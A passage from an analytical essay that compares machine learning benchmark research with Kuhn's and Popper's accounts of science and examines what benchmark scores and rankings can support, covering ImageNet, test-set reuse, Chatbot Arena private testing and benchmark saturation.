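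Strevens's rule fits benchmarks better than anything in Kuhn in one respect, since it combines complete freedom in private with a strict public standard. But the scientists Strevens describes use tests to choose between explanations, while benchmark researchers use leaderboards to choose between systems, and the winning system may come with no explanation. So benchmark research falls short even of Strevens's rule, which is much more permissive than Kuhn's.

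### Small novelties and personal failure

Kuhn was struck by how little normal scientists try to discover anything surprising. For example, several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted the result of his measurements of electrical force. Kuhn thought people devote their lives to such work because they can predict the result but not how they will reach it. He described solving a normal research problem as "achieving the anticipated in a new way".

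Kuhn's description of normal science fits a leaderboard well. Researchers expect the next result to be a slightly lower error rate, and the only question is how somebody will get it. Liberman's researchers, who tested themselves every hour and found it addictive, sound like the "proper sort of addict" that Kuhn thought normal science attracts.

Benchmark research only half fits Kuhn's account of failure. In that account, a result outside the expected range reflects on the scientist and not on nature, because nobody is questioning the framework. Physicists did not regularly test Newton's laws against alternatives, for example. In a benchmark field, a low score often counts against the method as well. Lotfi and colleagues recall that in the late 1990s support vector machines appeared to do better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers shifted their attention to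 support vector machines. This judgement against neural networks turned out to be premature.

Researchers committed to one type of model behave more as Kuhn would predict. If a neural network fails, they look for a mistake in the training or ask for more data. Kuhn's account of failure therefore fits fairly well among researchers who share a method, but poorly where several methods are competing for first place.

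### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million images. From 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of a yearly contest in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. A system could make five guesses per photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a neural network of the same general kind as LeNet-5, but much larger, and its builders trained it on graphics processors, which were originally designed to draw images on a screen.

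| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| Best entry, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 15.3% |
| Best entry, 2015 | 3.57% |

Two years of work on older methods had taken about two percentage points off the error rate on ImageNet. AlexNet took off another 11 points at once, and within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks. This looks like a scientific revolution, and people often call it one.

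But Kuhn says that a change of paradigm usually brings a significant change in what counts as a legitimate problem or a good solution. In one of his examples, many of Newton's contemporaries thought that a force acting across empty space was not an explanation, and they tried to find a mechanism for gravity. Scientists eventually stopped asking for one because they could not do without the *Principia*. In another, chemists before Lavoisier were supposed to explain why metals resemble one another and why some substances are acidic. Lavoisier's chemistry explained these things less well, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count that failure against a theory. In 2012, by contrast, vision researchers judged AlexNet by a measure they had chosen before it existed, and they kept that measure afterwards.

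AlexNet can be read as normal science rather than a revolution. On this reading, the framework is the practice of competing on benchmarks, and AlexNet was an unusually good solution to a puzzle that everybody already accepted. This explains why the argument ended so quickly. Kuhn thought that supporters of rival paradigms talk past each other because each side does best by its own criteria, but the people who lost in 2012 could see from the benchmark results that they had lost. The difficulty with this reading is that competing on benchmarks is a paradigm only in Kuhn's wider sense of a shared commitment. It doesn't give researchers a solution to copy, as a paradigm in the narrow sense would.

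Dotan and Milli defend the other reading, in which the standards did change and people failed to notice. They imagine two methods, one better when data is scarce and the other when it is plentiful, so the winner depends on how much data you choose to test them with. Neural networks are usually of the second kind, and Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet favored them by leading researchers to compare methods mainly where data and computing power were abundant. They reproduce an OpenAI chart in which the computing power behind leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 (growth of about 40% a year) and every 3.4 months afterwards (more than tenfold a year).

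They add that such a choice involves social values. A test that rewards very large datasets and powerful computers favours the organisations that own them and gives no credit for protecting privacy or using less energy. A researcher who cares more about privacy or energy use could reasonably have ranked the methods differently.

Dotan and Milli's argument is good, but the order of events weakens part of it. ImageNet was already a data-rich test in 2010, two years before a neural network won its competition, so its makers cannot have been following the standards of a deep learning movement that came later. The claim is more plausible for the years after 2012, when researchers made data-rich tests the norm.

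The two readings also imply different kinds of revolution for a benchmark field. If eighteenth-century chemists had kept a leaderboard for explaining the qualities of substances, Lavoisier's theory would have ranked below the one it replaced. Kuhn's revolutionaries often did worse by the old standard, and they won because their colleagues came to care about something else. If the measure stays fixed, a new method can replace the old one only by beating it on that measure.

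Machine translation shows how long that can take. Lotfi and colleagues note that researchers had proposed neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014, when computers, data and training methods had improved enough for neural systems to quickly become competitive. Benchmark scores eventually showed that the neural approach was better, but they gave little indication of its promise before then.

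One famous exception is the 2014 paper in which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fake examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. They explicitly did not claim that their samples were better than those of existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues use the case to show what benchmarks miss. It also shows that reviewers could recognize value that benchmarks missed, although nobody knows how many similar papers they rejected.

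### Settling disputes or setting them aside

Campolo's term "normalizing research" helps describe what happened to the losing side's arguments. He thinks Kuhn's account of the usual state of a science is backwards for AI, where conflict has been normal. Supporters of symbolic AI and of neural networks fought for decades, and critics have accused the field of alchemy and of selling snake oil. AlexNet's score showed that neural networks were better at labelling photographs, but it could not settle what seeing is or whether a mind is anything like a network.

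Campolo accepts that researchers who agree on a benchmark are then solving puzzles in something like Kuhn's sense, and he adds that scores can't explain why they agreed on that benchmark. This emphasis seems right to me, but normal science in Kuhn's own account also sets questions aside. Newtonians never found the mechanism for gravity that their predecessors had demanded, and they did excellent work without it. The difference from benchmark research is that the Newtonians had a theory of motion to put in its place.

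### Popper's objection and Kuhn's answer

In "Normal Science and its Dangers", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, Karl Popper concedes that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of it, but he thinks it is bad. He calls the normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", who has learned a technique without asking why it works and has become an applied scientist. Popper recalls a friend's complaint about engineering students who wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience. He considers this attitude a danger to science and even to civilisation.

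Popper also disputes Kuhn's history. He says the pattern of one ruling theory at a time fits astronomy but not the study of matter, where at least three theories have competed since antiquity and their supporters have argued fruitfully with one another. He thinks scientists are prisoners of their frameworks only in a "Pickwickian sense", because they can break out whenever they try, although they will then be in another, roomier framework.

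Kuhn replied in the same volume that if research requires a framework, scientists can't drop it at will, and that they have to work within it and explore it before they can break it. He wanted them to criticize fundamentals only on special occasions, whereas Popper wanted them to do it all the time.

Machine learning gives both Popper and Kuhn some support. The 2012 ImageNet contest supports Popper because people with very different approaches compared them directly, and most of the losers changed their minds. The 1990s and 2000s also support him, since several families of methods competed and their researchers could still understand one another. But the fall in ImageNet error from 15.3% to 3.57% came largely from people who had stopped asking whether neural networks were the right approach, and Kuhn said that researchers make this sort of progress when they stop questioning their basic assumptions.

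Popper complained that normal scientists learn techniques without learning the reasons for them. That complaint is harder to answer in machine learning than it was in physics. A physics student who applies a formula blindly can usually look up where it came from, but often nobody could have told a machine learning student why a trick worked. Leaderboards test systems very severely, but Popper wanted scientists to criticise theories, and in machine learning there may be no theory to criticise.

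### Is it just engineering?

Some people would say that this comparison is a mistake, because machine learning is engineering and should be judged by whether its products work. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* gives a careful version of this view. It distinguishes clear concepts, scientific understanding, and what Nguyen calls "operational rigor", meaning reliable performance in practice. In most sciences, reliable technology came from understanding, but in deep learning performance came first, and researchers are still trying to explain it.

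This accounts for the missing theory better than Kuhn does. But the work could still be normal science. Masterman thought that basic, applied and technological research were all habitual puzzle-solving. Kuhn himself distinguishes science from engineering by how problems are chosen instead. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he says that engineers, like many doctors, have to take on problems because people urgently need them solved, whatever tools are available, while scientists can choose problems they expect to solve.

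By that test, benchmark researchers look more like scientists than engineers. LeCun and his colleagues were doing engineering when they built a machine to read bank cheques, because the bank needed the amount even when the handwriting was hard to separate. The thousands of people who later competed on MNIST, where the digits were already neatly separated, were solving a puzzle, and no bank depended on their results.

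### How much of the comparison survives

Kuhn's account of researchers' motives fits benchmark research best. Benchmark researchers choose problems they can make progress on, they can predict the result but not how they will reach it, and they enjoy the work for the reasons he gave. His idea of an exemplar fits the years after 2012, when researchers had both a model problem in ImageNet and a model solution in AlexNet, but it fits the preceding 25 years poorly. As Kuhn described, researchers are assured that a solution exists for many popular benchmarks, but this assurance comes from human performance or from trial and error, and the Fragile Families Challenge shows that a benchmark can exist without it.

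Benchmark research mostly does not meet Kuhn's requirement that researchers connect their results to a theory, and this difference is important. Astronomers knew there was a problem with their account of the moon's motion because Newton's theory had given them a figure that didn't match what they observed. A researcher who hoped for an error rate of 15% and gets 20% may be disappointed, but the result doesn't contradict anything unless a theory predicted 15%.

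## What can be concluded from a benchmark score?

A benchmark score seldom tests a theory, but researchers still draw conclusions from it, some much safer than others. Suppose a system correctly labels 95% of a set of photographs. Somebody might conclude that it would do about as well on similar photographs, that it is better than a system that got 90%, or that it can see. The bolder conclusions need many more assumptions.

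Freiesleben and Zezulka sort out these assumptions with validity theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people. A psychologist who scores someone on number puzzles usually wants to know about the person's general intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call a hidden quality like this a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about it. In the version Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt, validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so ImageNet scores can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. They compare a chain of conclusions to a bridge with several spans, where one weak span may bring down the whole bridge.

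### New data of the same kind

The safest conclusion to draw from a benchmark score is an estimate of the system's expected error on new examples of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the test error as this estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The test examples must be separate random draws from a single population. There must also be enough of them.

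A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many are enough. For a model that somebody chose before seeing the test data, the chance that the test error on *n* examples is off by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Researchers usually test many models, though, and want none of the scores to be far off. The chance that at least one of *k* scores is off can't be more than the *k* separate chances added together, so it is at most 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to *δ*, the risk they are willing to run, and solving for *ε* gives the margin of error:

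ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For a test with 10,000 examples, like MNIST, and a risk of 5%, the margin for one model is the square root of ln(2/0.05)/20,000, which is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. For a thousand models the margin is 2.3 points, and for a million it is 3.0. Because the number of models enters the formula through a logarithm, testing a million times as many only about doubles the margin.

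(The MNIST system with 1.3% error had a margin of only 0.23 points. That calculation used the system's own low error rate, whereas this formula has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where chance has the most room to operate.)

All this assumes that researchers choose every model before they see any scores. In practice they test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this makes the model depend on the test data. The model's leaderboard score can then keep rising while its true performance stays the same.

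In an extreme example, a competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody could predict. By luck, some sets will score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. She reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets, so that all 1,000 are slightly better than chance on this test, and then submits their majority vote. Each set now contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it. Her final entry would score about 60% but would get only 50% on new questions. That is an error of 10 points, compared with a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance.

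*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general version. For *k* models fixed in advance and tested on *n* questions, the error is on the order of √(log k / n), but a strategy like this competitor's can push it up to about √(k/n). Each score can take *n* + 1 values, and a competitor who reacts to scores might respond differently to each. The number of models she could end up with therefore grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. The formula uses the logarithm of that number, so it contains *k* instead of log *k*. With 10,000 test questions, a few thousand rounds would make the guarantee worthless.

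### Why test sets have lasted

By this reasoning, popular benchmarks should have stopped working long ago. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pixelated pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Researchers ran many more tests than they published. Hardt says machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had recommended locking them in a vault.

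The best evidence on whether this did any harm comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set in two, as Netflix did in its contest. Scores on the public part appear on a leaderboard during the competition, while scores on the private part stay secret until the end and decide the winner. If competitors have adapted their models to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

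*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy as the metric, and in all but one of them the two scores rose together. In the exception, which involved robots recognising floor surfaces, the organisers confirmed a problem with how they had split the data. Two more competitions showed large gaps between the two scores among the leading entries. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people.

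Elsewhere the gaps were small. Among the top tenth of entries in one of the largest competitions, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by about one point. The gaps were still larger than expected under a simple model of chance, especially for the best entries, so competitors probably adapted to the public scores a little. Google Research had described unreliable leaderboards as "a widely observed phenomenon" in competitions, but this much larger body of evidence suggests that serious cases are rare.

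Mania and colleagues think part of the explanation is that models are alike. If a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one, testing it adds little chance of a misleading score through luck. They found that ImageNet models agreed with one another far more often than their accuracy alone would imply. For models fixed in advance, this similarity improved their guarantee about fourfold. Much larger improvements needed a further assumption about the models' predictions, so similarity is probably not the full explanation. They mention other factors that may also contribute, such as researchers learning less about the test set when they act only on results that beat the previous best.

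If similarity matters a lot, the monoculture that Koch and Peterson criticise has had a useful side effect, because test sets might become unreliable faster in a field with more varied methods.

### Rankings

Heavy reuse, then, does surprisingly little damage, far less than a slight change in the data. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and retested well-known models. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models did 11% to 14% worse on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking stayed the same.

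Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small, unintended differences in how they had gathered the images. Reuse is a poor explanation because researchers had had longer to adapt the newer models to the old test set, so those models should have lost the most, but they lost less than the older ones. The Kaggle results fit their explanation, since public and private scores there came from random parts of the same data and stayed close together. "Data of the same kind" therefore has a very narrow meaning, because even a careful attempt to repeat the collection procedure produced images different enough to change the scores substantially.

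Model rankings stayed largely the same under much larger changes in the data. Hardt reports that the order of popular models on CIFAR-10 mostly agrees with their order on ImageNet, though the images are very different. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, extended this work to language with a new test set for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and again found no sign that reuse had distorted the results.

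The most demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that Salaudeen and Hardt made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, each also improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

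Hardt argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. In his essay, he lists the usual complaints about narrow goals, gaming, bias and underpaid annotators, and then writes, "All of this is true." He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and thinks they worked despite these problems, for reasons nobody understood at the time.

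His conclusion about rankings is well supported for image classification, where several independent studies agree. It also explains how the field could make real progress even though scores don't carry over from one dataset to another. A researcher choosing which of two designs to build on needs the correct ranking much more than the exact error rates.

However, a ranking is only reliable when the differences between systems are reasonably large. In the Fragile Families Challenge, where every model predicted children's life outcomes badly, the scores were so close that winning was partly luck. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top-ranked model changed more than half the time for school grades and nearly a quarter of the time for perseverance.

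The ImageNot result also has a selection effect. Salaudeen and Hardt compared six learning algorithms already known for raising ImageNet scores. Their study shows that these successes weren't peculiar to ImageNet, but it can't show whether a method researchers had abandoned because of a poor ImageNet score would have done well on ImageNot.

Mistakes in the answer key can distort scores more than rankings. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of its multi-step physics questions, which found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore score only about 84% on those questions. The ranking might be affected much less, because random mistakes in the key lower every good system's score by roughly the same amount. Hardt's group has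 proved that when annotators are unreliable, it is best for ranking to collect just one label per example and label more examples. This reasoning is weaker if the mistakes aren't random, because a model that has learned the same popular misconception as the person who wrote the answer key will get credit for it.

### Claims about broad abilities

When one model outranks another on photographs from the web, people usually go on to say that computers have become better at seeing. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that this replaces a list of examples with a task that exists only as a description, such as "say what is in the picture". To justify the replacement, anyone making the claim has to argue that the examples cover what the description means and that the metric rewards doing the task well. Collecting more data from the same source can't settle either point.

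ImageNet does fairly well on coverage. Its makers picked the 1,000 classes mostly at random from more than 5,000, and tried to include objects in a range of sizes, poses and lighting. But they later added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder, which gives dogs more weight than almost anyone would give them in a test of vision. Each photograph also has only one official label, although by one estimate about 20% could reasonably have several.

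The contest partly made up for this by allowing five guesses per photograph, but this can give strange results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog sitting in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. Another that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets nothing, though most people would say it had understood the picture better. When researchers had experts list all the acceptable labels, the ranking of models stayed mostly the same, but the differences between them shrank.

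ImageNet is decent evidence of progress at the fairly specific task of naming objects in photographs. Many benchmarks for language models are supposed to measure something far broader, such as language understanding or general reasoning. Raji and colleagues argued against this practice in 2021. As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise the argument, a benchmark can faithfully represent a task only if the task is well specified. Understanding language is not well specified in the way that naming the digit in an image is, because nobody can say what a complete collection of language tasks would contain, and so nobody can draw a fair sample from it. Adding more tasks to the benchmark doesn't solve this problem, which also affects scores for honesty or harmlessness.

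A defender of general benchmarks could reply that psychologists have never had a complete list of intelligent behaviours either, yet their tests predict how people will do at school and work. If models that do well on one set of varied tasks also do well on new tasks, a combined score is useful even though nobody has defined what it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka have some sympathy with this argument. Someone choosing a language model needs to know how useful it is for many purposes, and can't test it on all of them.

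But the reply depends on evidence that has to be collected again for each kind of test-taker. Psychologists know from studies which abilities tend to go together in people. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that researchers can simply give language models tests designed for humans, since it isn't clear whether a model's abilities go together in the same way. They want a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, followed by checks that scores agree where the theory predicts agreement and differ where it predicts a difference. Raji and colleagues seem to be right about most existing benchmarks, whose makers offer no such theory. Their argument is weaker against a broad benchmark that has been shown to predict performance on new tasks.

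#### A score that doubled

Such checks matter partly because a model can raise its score by a shortcut, a method that improves the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the gain came almost purely from a shortcut. The experiment concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

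Singh and colleagues gave versions of a language model the same total amount of training, but took 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from the arena. As that share increased, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. The model had mostly become better at the kind of request that visitors to the arena's website send, so the doubled win rate does not mean that it became twice as good in general.

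LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show that anyone could double their performance on the arena itself. This is a fair objection to the claim about the arena, but the experiment is still good evidence that a score can rise greatly without much general improvement, which is what matters for construct validity.

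#### Right once or right every time

Claims about ability are also ambiguous, because "can do it" might mean once or reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. It has 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants of one task. One prompt is to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

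The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that allows failed attempts, so it could not distinguish them. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the questions, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient measure and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

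Arithmetic accounts for some of this. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. Ordinary leaderboards report the first number, but someone automating a process with many steps needs the second. The failures also had a pattern, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

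These figures probably overstate how unreliable models are on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the test examples aren't random draws, so the results don't show that the best models get 2% to 4% of easy questions wrong. They do show that a model can score nearly perfectly on single tries and still fail often on closely related ones.

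#### Low scores and decisions

Low scores also need careful interpretation. After the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families to find out why the predictions had failed. They concentrated on teenagers whose grades were far from the predictions. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Other errors came from events after the last interview. A later study of people in their forties predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53, more than twice the best result in the Challenge. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that life outcomes are hard to predict from the data people usually have, especially for young people in poor families.

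Making a decision based on a score requires further assumptions. Energy companies use weather models to plan how much fossil fuel power they will need when there is little sun or wind. The model with the lowest average error might be the wrong choice if it does badly on the days when a shortage would be most expensive. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that a rule for acting on scores should reflect what the outcomes are worth, treat different groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects. Test error measures none of these things, so even a perfectly valid score may be a bad reason to act.

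### What language models changed

The evidence that rankings are reliable comes mostly from a time when everyone trained on the same data, as on ImageNet, and researchers knew what each model had learned from. Companies now train language models on huge collections of internet text, and outsiders usually can't find out what they contain. This undermines the condition that the test data be independent of the model, because a company might have trained on the test questions by accident, or on a large amount of very similar material.

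Hardt compares this to an exam in which some students have crammed more than others, so that a worse student can beat a better one. He proposes training each model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all of them have the same preparation. This should work well for comparing models as starting points for further development. It is less useful to a customer who wants to know how a model will perform as sold, and it requires permission to train the model, which companies don't always give.

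#### Combined rankings

Language models can also attempt almost any task, so benchmark makers test them on many tasks and combine the results into one ranking. Hardt notes that this is a form of voting, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, shows that every method of combining rankings has serious defects. One defect is that adding candidates with no chance of winning can change who wins.

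Suppose models A and B compete on three tasks, and the benchmark orders them by average rank. A wins the first two tasks, B wins the third, and A comes first overall. Then two weaker models, C and D, enter. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. B now comes first overall, with an average rank of about 1.67 to A's 2, although neither model's performance has changed.

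| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only A and B** | | | | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| **With C and D** | | | | |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed any answers. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this reversal, but tasks with widely spread scores would then count for more than tasks with close scores. Hardt says that adding weak models does reorder the leaders of popular benchmarks, and that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking must be to such irrelevant changes. Benchmark makers added variety to measure general ability, but it also makes the ranking less stable.

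It has also become harder to find anyone to mark the answers. Some benchmarks use language models as judges, but Hardt says these favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

#### Private tests on the arena

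Chatbot Arena avoids several of these problems. Visitors keep writing new requests, so nobody can memorise the test, and people do the judging. The site turns their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking sports teams. It assumes that each model has a fixed strength, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the arena's scale, ignoring ties:

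chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means about 52%.

Singh and colleagues examined data on 243 models and about two million votes. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the arena. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the three months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the same period. The researchers found no private tests by academic groups.

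The Leaderboard Illusion objects to publishing only the best of several versions' scores, mainly on statistical grounds. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several is on average too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The researchers also ran a simulation, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place they say that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50.

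LMArena replied that these simulated gains came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It calculated that a company testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points through luck, and that the gain would disappear as new visitors voted on the released model. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 was unremarkable.

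The operators seem to be right about the size of this effect. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score roughly 14 points too high, which is close to their figure. But 17 points of noise was enough to put four other models between two identical ones, so small differences in rank on the leaderboard mean little, whoever is right about private testing.

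Besides a chance at a lucky score, a company that tests privately learns which of its versions arena visitors like best and collects their requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined. New votes will not cancel this advantage, because the chosen version really is better at pleasing these voters. According to The Decoder, the arena's operators see this as good because it means companies are improving their models for millions of people.

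Whether an arena score is a good guide for other users depends on how closely arena visitors' preferences match what those users need. Meta's Llama 4 entry is a reason for doubt. In April 2025 the arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. They then added the publicly available version separately. The original score may have been a good estimate of how much visitors liked the model they saw, but developers who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version.

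The operators have since changed some of their rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 30, still lets companies test several versions privately. A score from such tests now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that wants its score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested.

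## Can a field run by benchmarks notice that it is on the wrong course?

Kuhn thought scientists could safely work inside a "relatively inflexible box" because they loosen their restrictions when the paradigm stops working. Benchmark researchers usually have no theory whose predictions could fail, so they need some other sign that something is wrong.

Researchers could also be wrong in two ways. They might have settled on a worse method than one they have neglected, or they might be using a good method to raise a score that doesn't measure anything worth having. A benchmark is fairly well suited to exposing a bad method, but it is less clear how it could expose a bad benchmark.

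### Saturated tests

Saturation is the obvious sign to look for, because everybody can see it on the leaderboard. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a website that collected machine learning scores. Only about half had results from three or more dates. A program sorted the curves of record scores by shape where there was enough history. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat and then jumped.

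A curve may be flat because researchers have reached the highest score the data allow, run out of ideas, or lost interest, and it looks the same in each case. The 241 late jumps show that a stalled task often turns out to be solvable, but the curves don't show whether the old approach finally worked or somebody replaced it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation more exactly for 60 language model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are near the highest achievable score and statistics can't separate them. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s₁* and *s₅*, with the noise to expect from a test of *n* questions:

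noise = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

saturation index = exp( −[(s₁ − s₅) / noise]² )

The index is 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored that high. Lotfi and colleagues cite this study for the claim that saturation is now the norm, but 29 of 60 is slightly less than half.

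The figure of 29 also depends heavily on the √n. Ordinary statistics would divide by *n* itself. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want test size to dominate the results. To see how much this matters, suppose that a test has 10,000 questions, and that the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%:

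| How test size enters the formula | Questions the test counts as | Gap divided by noise | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, as in the study | 100 | 0.45 | 0.82 (high) |
| Full size | 10,000 | 4.5 | Practically 0 (very low) |

By the usual calculation, a two-point gap on a test this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the test would be rated highly saturated under the study's formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the count. The index also can't distinguish mastery from shared failure, as the researchers acknowledge. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at 30% would look as saturated as five models at 99%.

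Some of their findings about causes need similar care. They report that keeping the test data private gave no protection, but only four of the benchmarks were private. They also found less saturation in larger tests, which the formula partly guarantees, since a larger *n* means less noise. Their result on age is more interesting because it suggests that a new test may not stay useful for long. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the trend with age was too weak to rule out chance.

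Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly scores can rise even on a test built to be very hard. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected expert-level academic questions and kept only those that leading models of the time had failed. Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, when the best score was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain. The remaining 26 points may overstate the room for improvement, because some of the test's reference answers are wrong.

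### A harder test

None of this resembles a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Saturation through real mastery looks much more like what happened to a few paradigms, such as geometric optics, that Kuhn mentions in *The Response to Crisis*, his chapter on how normal science breaks down. They seemed to solve all of their problems, soon stopped providing research problems, and became tools for engineering. When nearly every system can read handwritten digits, researchers still have confidence in neural networks, and making a harder puzzle is a sensible response.

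Replacing a benchmark with a harder one may not help if the high scores came from shortcuts. Ott and colleagues point to language benchmarks on which systems soon did better than people, often because they had picked up on accidental patterns in the data that were no help on other data. A harder test may contain similar patterns, so it corrects the old one only if its makers have worked out what was wrong with the old test and designed the new one to expose that fault.

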